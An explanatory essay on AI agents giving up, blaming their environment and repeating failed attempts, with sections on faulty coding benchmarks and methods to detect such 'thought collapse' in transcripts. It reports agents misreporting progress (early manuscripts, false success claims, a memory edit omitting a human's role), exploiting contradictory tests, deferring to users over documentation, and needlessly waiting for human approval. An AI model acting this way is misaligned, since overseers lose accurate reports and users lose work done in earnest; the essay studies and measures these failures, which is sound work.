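- After the agents had given up repeatedly, the dispatcher no longer asked which experiment to try next, but whether to continue at all. It waited for a human decision that it did not need, and a whole night of computing time went to waste.
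- After several failures, the system announced that the project was ready to write up and produced a manuscript, although key experiments were unfinished.
- When results were mediocre, the system kept the same algorithm and settings round after round, until a person repeatedly ordered it to explore alternatives.

The agent that wrote its manuscript early had abandoned the problem without saying so, which is easy to miss because a manuscript looks like progress. The refusal to explore resembles the Dijkstra transcript, in which the model kept returning to Bellman–Ford.

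Agon logs the time, cost, context use and tool use of every agent, but Sun and colleagues describe these episodes in general terms, without transcripts, counts or output lengths. They also don't say which models were involved, and Agon can assign different models to different roles. One agent showed the opposite of thought collapse when it couldn't get a model running. It tried a different improvisation each time, although it only needed to read the manual.

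Sun and colleagues attribute the quitting to a lack of motivation. They contrast Agon with a cat that keeps trying to open a locked food container for twenty days. But they point out that the system has no experience of how first experiments usually turn out, which would be a gap in knowledge rather than motivation. Suppose half of all ideas are good, and bad ideas always fail. If bugs ruin the first experiment for 80 percent of the good ideas, one failure lowers the chance that an idea is good only from 50 to 44 percent. A system that assumed bugs ruin only 10 percent of these experiments would put the chance at 9 percent, and stopping would look sensible. If this gap in knowledge causes the quitting, telling the system how often first experiments fail should make it more persistent.

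A long history of failures cannot explain why an agent quits after one result, but it could explain the dispatcher's behavior, which appeared only after other agents had repeatedly given up. However, under Agon's instructions, the dispatcher should ask the user for help when an agent repeatedly fails, so it may have been applying this rule too broadly.

The builders classified each behavior by whether the system could notice it and what it would take to repair it.

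| Behavior | Can the system notice it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping after a first negative result | Yes | Agents that check each other's work in a loop |
| Waiting because further action seems futile | Yes | New instructions from a person each time |
| Writing up too early | Yes | Agents that check each other's work in a loop |
| Refusing to explore alternatives | No | A person who watches and steps in |

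A second summary in the same paper contradicts the first row by listing premature abandonment among the failures that the system cannot detect and that nothing currently fixes. The loop most relevant to early write-ups uses a reviewer agent, which starts with a fresh context and returns the project to the scientist agent if the evidence is incomplete. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the system gave up with and without this check.

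An appendix that Agon generated describes one robotics project in more detail. The builders added the auditor after 22 iterations to catch unchecked results, not agents that quit. Two days later, the auditor approved an experiment whose results files were empty. When the builders gave a snapshot of the project to a single model, it caught the error immediately. The appendix also mentions a comparison experiment that failed 13 times on two servers before producing valid data, so Agon does sometimes persist.

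Agon's agents hand work to each other through shared files, so an agent that starts with an empty conversation can still read in them that a project is hopeless or finished. A fresh start may therefore require correcting the files as well as clearing the conversation.

### Blaming the software in AI Village

AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which agents built on models from several companies use computers and a shared chat to pursue broad goals. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* is an account by Kozobarich and Horwitz, regular observers with no ties to the project.

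Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro once led the other agents in a week of debugging, and they documented 26 supposed bugs. The project's director told them most of the problems were user error. On the last day of a chess tournament, Gemini reported "game-breaking bugs" to the staff, who suggested that it do its best with workarounds. Gemini accused the staff of not taking its report seriously and quit the tournament, so it both openly gave up and blamed outside causes.

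The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not accept the director's explanation either and asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. The bugs could not be reproduced, and the evidence suggested that the agent had made mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself and left out the director's role, so an agent's own notes are poor evidence of why it failed.

AI Digest's November 2026 profile, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, says the agent had real trouble with text input and the browser but blamed its tools before checking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the profile, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies.

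AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how the project also tried to correct Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation of its failures. By 2026, Gemini had written a manifesto about a "hostile, intelligent adversary" in its system. The staff asked the other agents to help, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others questioned the theory and urged Gemini not to take down its firewall. Within nine minutes, Gemini had concluded that everything worked, and its memory still contained the correction a week later.

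Gemini then returned to its assigned goals but was no better at them, and it began to blame bugs instead of an adversary. According to AI Village, Gemini mostly clicks in the wrong places and has odd ideas about how to solve technical problems. The false belief had apparently kept Gemini from working on its goals but was not the main reason for its failures. This is weak evidence because it comes from one agent with no comparison. AI Digest also reports that a retraction of the sabotage theory did not last long.

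Gemini also kept producing output. When it was blocked, it posted hundreds of nearly identical messages beginning "I will wait", and in the autumn of 2026 it wrote more than 4,400 poems.

Gemini's reasoning is harder to judge. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that they saw only a summary of it, written by a smaller model, partly because the relaxed tone did not match Gemini's messages. If so, the length of the visible reasoning does not show how much effort Gemini made.

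### The comparison with learned helplessness

Sun and colleagues call some of this behavior "learned helplessness", as do Kozobarich and Horwitz. In psychology, the term means that a person or animal stops trying to change a bad situation after experiences in which nothing it did helped. In experiments published in 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier found that dogs given electric shocks they could not stop often failed to escape later shocks that they could have avoided.

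Agon's dispatcher superficially fits this description, since it stopped acting after failures even though it had what it needed to continue. The AI Village case fits less well. Other agents there, mainly Claude models, stopped attempting tasks because the Gemini agents, not their own failures, had convinced them that the environment was broken. In the later intervention, the other agents rejected Gemini's theory, so such beliefs do not always spread.

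The comparison is between similar behaviors, and does not establish a shared cause or whether a model feels helpless. The dogs carried a lasting change into a new situation, while a model may only be responding to a record of failure in its context or files.

Seligman and Maier's design suggests an experiment. They compared the helpless dogs with dogs that received the same shocks but could stop them, and the dogs with control later escaped normally. An experimenter could give one copy of a model real verdicts on its programs and send the same sequence of verdicts to a second copy, whatever it submitted. Each copy would then attempt a new, solvable task in its own conversation. If the second copy explored less, the cause would be its lack of control over the verdicts, because both copies had received the same number of failures.

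### Quitting and self-blame in coding tools

*Self-loathing AI* (Cook, 2025) reproduces a message in which Gemini quit a programming task and blamed both the test and itself. Gemini wrote that "the code is cursed, the test is cursed, and I am a fool" and said it would delete all the files it had created. Without the earlier attempts, readers can't tell whether Gemini had been trying fewer ideas before it quit.

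PC Gamer describes another case, in which a user left Gemini to debug a compiler in the code editor Cursor. Gemini's output was at first "cautiously optimistic" about its latest fix, but after repeated failures Gemini insulted itself over and over. The final output was long and repetitive, more like the loops that Pipis and colleagues studied than a shortened attempt. Android Authority reported that Google knew of an "infinite looping bug" and was working on a fix. Such a bug would explain the repetition, but not why Gemini said it was quitting.

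### Long sessions and early finishes

An agent may also finish early because it is running out of context or time. In the forum post *GPT-5.6 High/Very High now feels like performative reasoning* (2026), a user reported an apparent new cutoff after 25 or 26 minutes on long tasks. The user also found the model less reliable at development and debugging with a long context, although it still spent time on the work and read a lot of material. This is one person's impression, and a time limit would shorten an attempt whether or not earlier attempts had failed.

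Sun and colleagues saw that in long projects, Agon's writing agent read only the most recent experiment logs and lost track of the original hypothesis, so the manuscript became a list of experiments. An agent that no longer sees the full task could also stop too soon. Rodionov and colleagues showed that even unrelated text can shorten reasoning.

To test whether an agent stops early because it is running out of context, a developer could pause it just before it stops and continue the same conversation with a larger context window. The agent would need to know about the larger window, since it may be responding to its own estimate of the space left. If it then keeps working, the failures in the conversation were not enough to make it stop.

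Agents also stop early because they accept an easier goal. Sun and colleagues cite DeployBench, a 2026 benchmark in which 97 of 154 agent failures (63 percent) happened because the agent confirmed that it had met a weaker target than the task required and then stopped. Stopping because the agent believes it has finished is different from giving up, even if the transcripts look the same.

None of these accounts documents the full pattern of thought collapse, in either current frontier models or older ones. Agon's dispatcher comes closest because it became less willing to continue as failures accumulated, but its builders did not measure the length or variety of its attempts.

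### Reasoning that stops at 516 tokens

The service that runs a model may also shorten its reasoning. In late June 2026, the developer vguptaa45 filed the issue *GPT-5.5 Codex reasoning-token clustering* in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the developer's usage records, GPT-5.5's reasoning often ended at exactly 516 tokens, with smaller clusters around 1,034 and 1,552.

According to the article *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026), the developer examined 390,195 responses from 865 sessions and found 3,363 that stopped at exactly 516 reasoning tokens. The article gives rates of 44.0 percent for GPT-5.5, 19.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and 0.34 percent for GPT-5.2, but does not explain what these are percentages of. The 3,363 cases make up less than 1 percent of all responses, so the 44 percent probably refers to a narrower group, such as responses with at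 least 516 reasoning tokens.

Another user ran the same hard problem ten times. Four runs stopped at 516 tokens and gave wrong answers, while the other six used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and gave correct ones. If length were unrelated to correctness, the four wrong answers would all fall on the four short runs only once in 210 times. Stopping early therefore probably hurt accuracy, at least on this problem.

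The three numbers are exactly 518 apart, which suggests a mechanical cause. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the length of reasoning depends on an effort setting and the complexity of the task. Those factors alone would normally produce a spread of lengths, not clusters at fixed points. Some users guessed that the system assigns reasoning budgets in fixed steps close to multiples of 512, with the smallest going to tasks judged easy. Users also reported that adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt restored longer reasoning. That would fit the guess that difficulty was misjudged, but it does not show whether the model or the surrounding software makes the judgment. The developer who filed the issue did not claim to have proved hidden truncation.

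OpenAI had given no official explanation by July 9, 2026. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes its earlier investigation of similar complaints, that Codex had got worse around September 2025. OpenAI began that investigation even though its main product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem. Its engineers found a bug in how the system sampled tokens, but the bug affected few sessions. User complaints can therefore lead to the discovery of a real technical fault that doesn't explain most of them.

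In a more general forum thread, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, one reply asked users to reproduce their problem in a new Codex chat and send in the session ID. Starting a new chat also helps rule out thought collapse, because if the reasoning stops at 516 tokens on the first attempt, earlier failures in the conversation cannot be the cause.

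## When the environment really is at fault

Blaming the tests is a mistake only if the tests are sound. They were sound in the Dijkstra transcript, but many of the tests that researchers use to train and grade coding agents are not. There are four possible cases:

| | The model blames the environment | The model does not blame it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound environment | False alarm: the model overlooks its own mistake and may stop working | Correct: the model looks for the mistake in its own solution |
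| Faulty environment | True report: someone can repair the test or tool | Missed fault: the model wastes effort trying to fix a correct solution |

A model usually can't tell at first whether an unexpected failure comes from the environment or from its own work. A good agent therefore reruns the failing test, compares it with the task statement and reports what it finds. It then continues with any work the fault doesn't block. For example, if one of five tests contradicts the task, the agent can still satisfy the other four.

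### Faults in coding benchmarks

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks built from real software problems. An agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and writes a fix. Hidden tests then grade the fix. Most of these tests come from the original developers, who wrote them to confirm their own fix, so a different fix that works equally well can fail them.

Engineers had already screened the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified for such faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a further audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 percent of the tasks had serious faults. That share does not apply to the whole benchmark, because faults are most likely among the tasks that models fail. But the roughly 82 faulty tasks in the audit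 alone make up 16 percent of the benchmark.

In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that the description didn't specify. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, and its tests rejected any solution without a function named "get_annotation". In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests checked fixes for three bugs.

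OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted this advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an agent-assisted review found 27.4 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1 percent broken. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports another audit of the full set, which judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

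*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The table counts each task once, under its main fault.

| Fault | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The grading software or test environment was faulty | 247 |
| The tests required something the task did not state | 141 |
| The tests missed part of the change or checked incidental details | 34 |
| The task gave away part of the solution or the tests | 22 |
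| The task contradicted the tests | 15 |
| Other | 21 |

The total overstates how many tasks were unusable, because the team changed only grading files in 223 of them. Still, some of the faults resemble excuses a struggling agent might make. The test runner sometimes started up to 128 parallel processes, crashed and reported "no tests ran". In another case, the grader skipped a test because a program was missing from the test machine, then counted the test as failed.

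Some other benchmarks have far fewer faults than SWE-Bench Pro. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), 63 percent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks passed a quality check, while 93 percent of SWE-bench Multilingual tasks and 97 percent of DeepSWE tasks passed the same check.

### How often a failure is unfair

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two models judge whether each task's tests demanded more than the task stated, and flagged a task only if both models agreed that they did. This method flagged 89 percent of the tasks that earlier audits had found too strict and 4 percent of the tasks known to be sound. It flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

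To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements. They then regraded 2,186 failed solutions from the 30 best agents, and 61 percent passed. Some of these solutions may still be wrong, since loosening any test lets more programs pass. When they forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29 percent of failed solutions passed.

As a rough estimate from these results, at most about a third of an average agent's failures were unfair. The 30 agents solved an average of 31 percent of the 117 flagged tasks and 88 percent of the other 383, so an average agent failed about 81 flagged tasks and 46 others. The loosened tests would have turned about 44 of these 127 failures into passes. It is reasonable for a strong agent on this benchmark to suspect the tests after a failure.

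Failures by other agents can also help locate the fault. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) found three SWE-bench tasks that all eight agents had failed for the same reason, and the benchmark's maintainers confirmed a bug in each. In one task, every agent had passed all the tests, but the software recorded a failure. An agent working alone does not have this evidence. Many agents can also fail a sound task because they share a weakness.

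### Tests that accept wrong programs

Tests can also be too weak. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, a program had to find the number that makes up more than half of a list. Its running time could grow only in proportion to the list's length, even in the worst case, and it could use only a small, fixed amount of extra memory.

The target algorithm, the Boyer–Moore majority vote, goes through the list once, keeping a candidate and a counter. The counter goes up when the next number matches the candidate and down when it does not. When the counter is at zero, the next number becomes the candidate. Every other number can cancel at most one copy of the majority number, so the majority number is the candidate at the end.

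Gemma-4-12B submitted a different program, which picks 64 positions with a random number generator and counts how often the number at each position occurs in the list. If the positions were truly random, each pick would have a better than even chance of hitting the majority number, so the chance that all 64 miss would be less than 1 in 2^64.

But the program always starts its random number generator from the same value, so it picks the same positions in every list of a given length. Anyone who knows these positions can fill the rest of the list with one number and put other numbers in the picked positions. If the list has more than 128 entries, the repeated number makes up more than half of it, and the program misses this majority. The tests included no such list, and the program passed.

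Zhao and colleagues checked every accepted program by hand and did not count false positives like this one as successes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that an average of 7.8 percent of accepted solutions on SWE-bench Verified failed when the researchers ran all of the developers' tests.

A test can also correctly reject a program but give a misleading reason. Another way to find the majority number is to keep a separate count for every number, which normally takes time proportional to the length of the list but uses too much memory. Zhao and colleagues' tests rejected such programs for exceeding the time limit, so a model told only "timeout" could reasonably object that its method was fast enough.

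### Tools that stop working

A model that correctly reports a fault in its environment still hasn't completed the task. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find another route after a tool failed. The models answered 830 questions about databases and could search 4,450 functions for retrieving the data. Every question had at least two separate routes to the answer. When a model tried one route, the software disabled the function and returned a message saying that it was unavailable and suggesting that the model try another.

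| Model | Accuracy with working tools | Accuracy with disabled tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Every model lost more than a third of its accuracy, even though the error message made the cause clear. In 53 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the model's search results, so giving up was not the main problem. When Qwen 2.5 had only three functions to choose from, disabling one did little harm.

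Wang and colleagues also removed every way to reach the answer, so stopping was the right choice. Llama 3.3 stopped early fairly often, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept going. None of these models is a reasoning model, so current agents may behave differently.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests so that an agent could pass only by exploiting them or departing from the task description. Some tests required a wrong value, and others required two different results from the same input. Agents could read the tests and had instructions to stop and explain if a test was flawed.

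On SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 still passed 54 percent and o3 passed 49 percent. When the researchers let the agents end an attempt by flagging the task for a human, the pass rates fell to 9 percent for GPT-5 and 12 percent for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Results on the original, sound tasks got only slightly worse, so the option probably caused few false alarms. However, pass rates measure honesty only indirectly, because an agent that failed may have run out of attempts without reporting anything.

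The instructions also mattered. On a set of shorter programming problems, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85 percent of the contradictory tasks when the prompt did not mention flawed tests. With instructions to stop and explain such flaws, GPT-5 passed 1 percent and o3 33 percent. A model may therefore fail to report a fault because its instructions do not ask it to.

Agents also differ in how readily they contradict a user. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and software. In some scenarios, the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. In all six of its replies, Codex went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did so in six replies each. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in all six replies in one coding tool but in only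 three of six in another, so the surrounding software also affects whether an agent reports a problem.

### How far to trust a model's complaint

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether a task contradicted its tests before any agent tried to solve it. The model missed 39.8 percent of the contradictions the researchers planted and reported a contradiction in 2.3 percent of the unaltered tasks. The share of its reports that are correct depends on how common contradictions are. The table applies these two rates to 1,000 tasks.

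| Share of tasks with a fault | True reports | False alarms | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 23 | 21% |
| 10% | 60 | 21 | 74% |
| 30% | 181 | 16 | 92% |

The same model would usually be wrong to blame carefully checked tests and usually right to blame poor ones. Subtler faults would be harder to detect than planted contradictions. A model may also judge less accurately just after failing several times than when it first reads the task.

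### Credit and blame

People often credit themselves for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, which is called self-serving bias. A questionnaire or an invented story could test whether a model expresses this bias, but wouldn't show how the model explains its own failed work.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) provides some evidence about models' own work from 20,574 real sessions with developers. Some agents blamed a build failure on the cache, a store of temporary files, when the cause was in a particular file. Others said that a test or an upload had succeeded, but the next turn showed it had not. These cases look self-serving, but careless diagnosis could also produce them.

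A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations. It would show a model the same failed program, labeled either as the model's own work or as another programmer's, with sound tests in half the cases and faulty tests in the other half. A model with a self-serving bias would blame sound tests more often when the program was labeled as its own. The experiment should also include wrong programs that pass weak tests, like the one for the majority task, because a model with this bias would question such a pass less often when the program was labeled as its own.

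### Training models to report faults

Penalizing every complaint about the tests to stop false alarms would also suppress true reports, and models encounter many faulty tests during training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents, using two families of models as auditors. At least one family concluded that the tests in 1,091 of the tasks (48 percent) could reject a correct solution, and both upheld this verdict for 963. On such tasks, a model can already lose reward for a correct solution, and with the penalty it would also lose reward for pointing out the fault.

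It would be better to reward accurate reports. Developers could mix sound tasks with tasks in which they have planted a fault, then reward true reports and penalize false alarms. The size of the penalty should reflect the cost of a mistake. Suppose a true report saves two hours of work and a false alarm costs an engineer ten minutes. If p is the chance that the environment is at fault, a report is worthwhile when

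120 × p > 10 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above about 8 percent.

This calculation applies to an agent that keeps working after it reports the problem. In *ImpossibleBench*, flagging a task ended the attempt, so an agent that raised a false alarm lost any chance of solving the task. False alarms would do much less harm if the agent could report a problem without having to stop.

### What a report should contain

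When a program fails a test, either the program or the test may be wrong. The best evidence that the test is wrong is an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose a network has a link of length 4 from point 1 to point 2, one of length 1 from point 1 to point 3, and one of length 2 from point 3 to point 2. The shortest route from point 1 to point 2 goes through point 3 and has length 3, so a test that requires the answer 4 is wrong.

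Other kinds of complaint need different evidence:

- **An unstated requirement.** The model should supply a solution that follows the task statement and fails only because of the extra requirement. The SWE-Gym audit accepted no verdict on judgment alone, and its agents ran the tests on a concrete alternative solution.
- **A contradiction.** The model should quote the relevant sentence of the task and the line of the test that conflicts with it. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which has a model decide whether a test or a specification is at fault, discards a verdict if the quotation is not word for word.
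- **A crash or a broken tool.** The model should give the exact command, the error message and the result of a second run. Some tests depend on timing and fail only occasionally, so one failure is weak evidence.
- **An impossible time limit.** The model could submit a program that only reads through the data once. If any correct solution has to read all the data and even this program times out, the limit is too strict.

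The model in the Dijkstra transcript had no such evidence. It had only failed to find a faster method, which does not show that none exists.

Sometimes a model can prove that a task is contradictory. Biyani and Dvijotham's system, SpecGuard, translates the task and the tests separately into Lean and checks whether any program could satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved 51.1 percent of the planted contradictions and missed 8.1 percent. But it reached no conclusion in 34.9 percent of cases, so it detected slightly fewer contradictions than the same model did by judgment alone. A proof also applies to the original task and tests only if the translation is faithful, and a manual check found that 52 of 60 translations were.

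People still need to check the reports. Dan and colleagues had engineers review 200 tasks that two audits had flagged, and the engineers rejected the complaint in 45 of them. For each claim, the engineers had to cite the file and line that supported their decision. An agent can do the same only if it can see the failing test. If the tests are hidden and the agent sees only "wrong answer", it has little to cite except the task statement and its own program.

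## Detecting thought collapse in transcripts

To find thought collapse in a transcript, an analyst has to compare the rounds of a trial. This requires a record of how many tokens the model wrote in each round, what it submitted, the verdict and, if the provider releases it, the reasoning trace. The record should also show when a person sent a message or the software condensed the earlier conversation, because either can change what the model does next.

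### What to measure

Length is the simplest measure. If L_t is the number of tokens the model writes in round t, including its reasoning but not the output of its tools, the relative length of the round is

r_t = L_t / L_1

If a model uses 6,000 tokens in round 1 and 1,500 in round 8, the relative length of round 8 is 0.25. Round 1 can be a misleading baseline because the model spends part of it understanding the task, so the analyst should check that the decline continues after round 2. The analyst should also treat a round separately if the context window had fewer tokens left than the model used in round 1, because the limit alone could have shortened that round.

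The second measure is the number of distinct approaches in each round. An approach is a kind of algorithm, a way of storing the data or some other central idea for a solution. It counts only if the model explains how it would work or why it would fail, rather than just naming it. The analyst should also count how many approaches had not come up earlier in the trial, because a model can discuss the same ones in every round.

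The third measure is the repeat share:

repeat share = submissions that match an earlier failed one / all submissions after the first failure

Exact matching is easy but misses repeated programs with trivial edits. A normalized comparison first removes comments and spacing and renames variables in order of appearance, but it can still miss a repeated method. For example, the last program in both unsolved Dijkstra trials was Bellman–Ford with a check that stops early when nothing changes. A normalized comparison would count a version without this check as a different program, although both are too slow in the worst case for the same reason. A person or a language model therefore has to judge whether an edit addresses the cause of the failure.

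With an open-weight model, an analyst can also measure the tendency to repeat before a repeat occurs. *Feedback That Backfires* compares the probability of a failed command before and after the failure enters the transcript:

G = log P(command, before) − log P(command, after)

A negative G means the failure made the command more likely. Among four candidate commands, the probability of the failed one rose from 6 to 54 percent.

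The fourth measure is abandonment, which the analyst codes as none, open (the model announces it) or hidden (the model submits work it has already recognized as a failure). *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which covers 6,390 transcripts, reports that one model refused about 30 percent of its tasks through the tool for submitting answers. A count of submissions would have recorded these refusals as attempts.

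For the last measure, external attribution, the analyst records what the model blames and whether the accusation is true, false or impossible to check. A reference solution that passes the tests is better evidence than the model's own argument. In the Dijkstra task, programs timed out after about 2.01 seconds, and the model's successful program needed at most 0.85 seconds, so the complaint that the time requirement was wrong was false.

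An analyst could flag an unsolved trial if, in the last third of its rounds, the median relative length is below 0.5 and the model tries no new approach. These thresholds are arbitrary, so the analyst should choose them before reading the transcripts and report whether other values change the result. The rule can flag a trial even if the model neither abandons problem-solving nor blames the test environment.

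### Why averages can mislead

The average number of tokens per trial can fall from one round to the next even if no trial gets shorter. Suppose five trials solve the task in round 1 with 8,000 tokens each, and five others never solve it and use 3,000 tokens each in every round. The average falls from 5,500 tokens in round 1 to 3,000 in round 2 because the trials that solved the task have ended.

Averaging can also hide a real decline in attempt length. On the mathematics problems that Wang and colleagues studied, successful attempts were shorter than failed ones. If short, successful trials end early, the average length of the remaining trials rises.

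Zhao and colleagues plot output tokens by round but do not specify in the caption which trials each point includes. Their description of the transcripts supports a real decline in at least some trials, but the plot alone cannot show how much of the decline comes from trials ending.

Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing rounds within the same trials. To compare rounds 1 and 10, they use only trials that reached round 10 and calculate each one's relative length. In the example above, the five unsolved trials all have a relative length of 1, so the apparent decline disappears. The median is a better summary than the mean here. If output halves in one trial and doubles in another, the mean relative length is 1.25, even though the two changes are proportionally equal.

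This comparison leaves out trials that ended before round 10. If the software lets a model stop early, these trials may include the clearest cases of thought collapse. The analyst should group trials by the round they ended in and count separately how many ended because the model gave up.

### Survival analysis

Survival analysis estimates the time until an event, even when some cases leave the data before the event happens. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live after a treatment when some are still alive at the end of the study. For thought collapse, the event is the first lasting abandonment, such as the first of three rounds in a row without a new approach or a meaningful repair. A trial that reaches the round limit without this event is censored, so the analyst knows only that abandonment had not happened by then.

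The hazard is the risk of abandonment in a given round among trials that are still active:

h_t = trials abandoned in round t / trials active at the start of round t

The Kaplan–Meier curve multiplies the chances of getting through each round:

S(t) = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_t)

The table applies this to 100 invented trials.

| Round | Active at start | Solved | Abandoned | Hazard | S(t) |
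|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 75 | 15 | 6 | 8.0% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 54 | 8 | 8 | 14.8% | 74.5% |

By round 3, the model has abandoned 19 of the 100 trials. The curve gives a higher figure, 25.5 percent, because it estimates the share of trials the model would have abandoned if it had solved none. This estimate assumes that the model would have been as likely to abandon the solved trials as the others, which is doubtful if it started the solved ones with better ideas. An analyst should report both figures.

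A rising hazard of abandonment is stronger evidence of a change during the trial than a falling one. The hazard can fall without any such change, because the trials most prone to abandonment end first.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used survival analysis to study when agents give in during a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or took the smaller reward, which ended the run. Waiting required no problem-solving, and the agents received no failed verdicts. The results therefore don't show how common thought collapse is, although the same method would work for measuring it.

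Agents took the smaller reward in 14,025 of 84,540 runs. A language model sorted their stated reasons into seven categories. Craving or impulse accounted for 42.6 percent of the reasons in the first six steps but 16.0 percent in the last six. Fatigue accounted for 19.7 percent in the last six steps, compared with 10.6 percent overall. Bogdanov and colleagues do not think the models were getting tired. The models may have reproduced the way people write about waiting, or fatigue may have become a natural excuse as the number of steps grew.

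The study classified only the reasoning of agents that gave in. Agents that kept waiting may have written about fatigue just as often, so the figures cannot show whether such language predicts giving in. A study of thought collapse would also need to classify the reasoning from rounds in which the model kept trying.

Bogdanov and colleagues also estimated how each condition affected the hazard:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + Xβ

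Here, α_t is the baseline for each step, X describes the conditions and β gives their effects. Telling an agent to act as a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of giving in by 8.65. If the risk at some step were 2 percent for an agent acting as an adult, it would be about 15 percent for one acting as a child. For thought collapse, X could include the kind of feedback and the length of the context. But failures usually accumulate as the context grows, so this calculation cannot reliably separate their effects without an experiment.

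### The Dijkstra transcripts, coded

The table applies the coding scheme to rounds from the three Dijkstra transcripts in the revised version of Zhao and colleagues' paper. The transcripts leave out passages, so they cannot be used to measure length, and the models may have considered more approaches than the table lists. "Nearest point next" is the central idea of Dijkstra's algorithm. Floyd–Warshall is another standard method, but it is too slow for this task.

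| Trial | Round | Approaches | Submission | Abandonment | Outside blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier, unsolved | 3 | Bellman–Ford, nearest point next | Timed out | None | None |
| No verifier, unsolved | 10 | Bellman–Ford | Repeated method | Hidden | Time requirement (false) |
| No verifier, unsolved | 20 | None | Repeated method | Open and hidden | None |
| Self-verifier, solved | 1 | Floyd–Warshall, Bellman–Ford | None | Open | Request (false) |
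| Self-verifier, solved | 3 | Bellman–Ford | First use in this trial, timed out | Hidden | None |
| Self-verifier, solved | 4 | Nearest point next | Accepted | None | None |
| Self-verifier, unsolved | 10 | Nearest point next, Bellman–Ford | Repeated method | Hidden | None |
| Self-verifier, unsolved | 20 | Bellman–Ford | Repeated method | Hidden | Time requirement (false) |

In the unsolved trial with self-verification, the model still mentioned the right idea in round 10 but attributed it to Prim's algorithm and submitted Bellman–Ford instead. Counting approaches would therefore make this round look better than the submission does.

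The table also shows why phrases are weak evidence. A search for "I give up" would flag round 1 of the trial that succeeded three rounds later. The same search would find nothing in the late rounds of the unsolved trial with self-verification, where the model kept submitting a method that had already failed.

Keyword searches can also miss refusals. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched transcripts of security challenges for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently.

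A repeated submission is stronger evidence because the model has already seen the result. But a model may also run the same program again to check whether a test fails only occasionally, and at temperature zero it may produce the same output from the same context. The second explanation is unlikely in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which used a temperature of 1.0. One hopeless submission is weaker evidence than a series of them. In round 3 of the solved trial, the model submitted a method it had already called too slow, then found the solution in the next round.

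### Language-model judges

Reading thousands of rounds by hand is slow, so evaluators often use a language model as a judge to label them. The prompt should define each category, give examples that do and do not fit, and ask the judge to quote the passage that supports its label. It should also tell the judge to separate reasoning that explores an option from reasoning that reaches a conclusion, as the prompt in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) does. With this instruction, a judge should be less likely to treat "I give up" as final if the model then continues.

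Dubois and colleagues warn that judges can favor longer texts. When checking for thought collapse, a judge may therefore rate a late round as less thoughtful merely because it is short. The judge should list each approach with a quotation, rather than rate effort, so that a program can count the entries. Showing the judge the rounds in random order and without their numbers may also reduce bias toward finding a decline.

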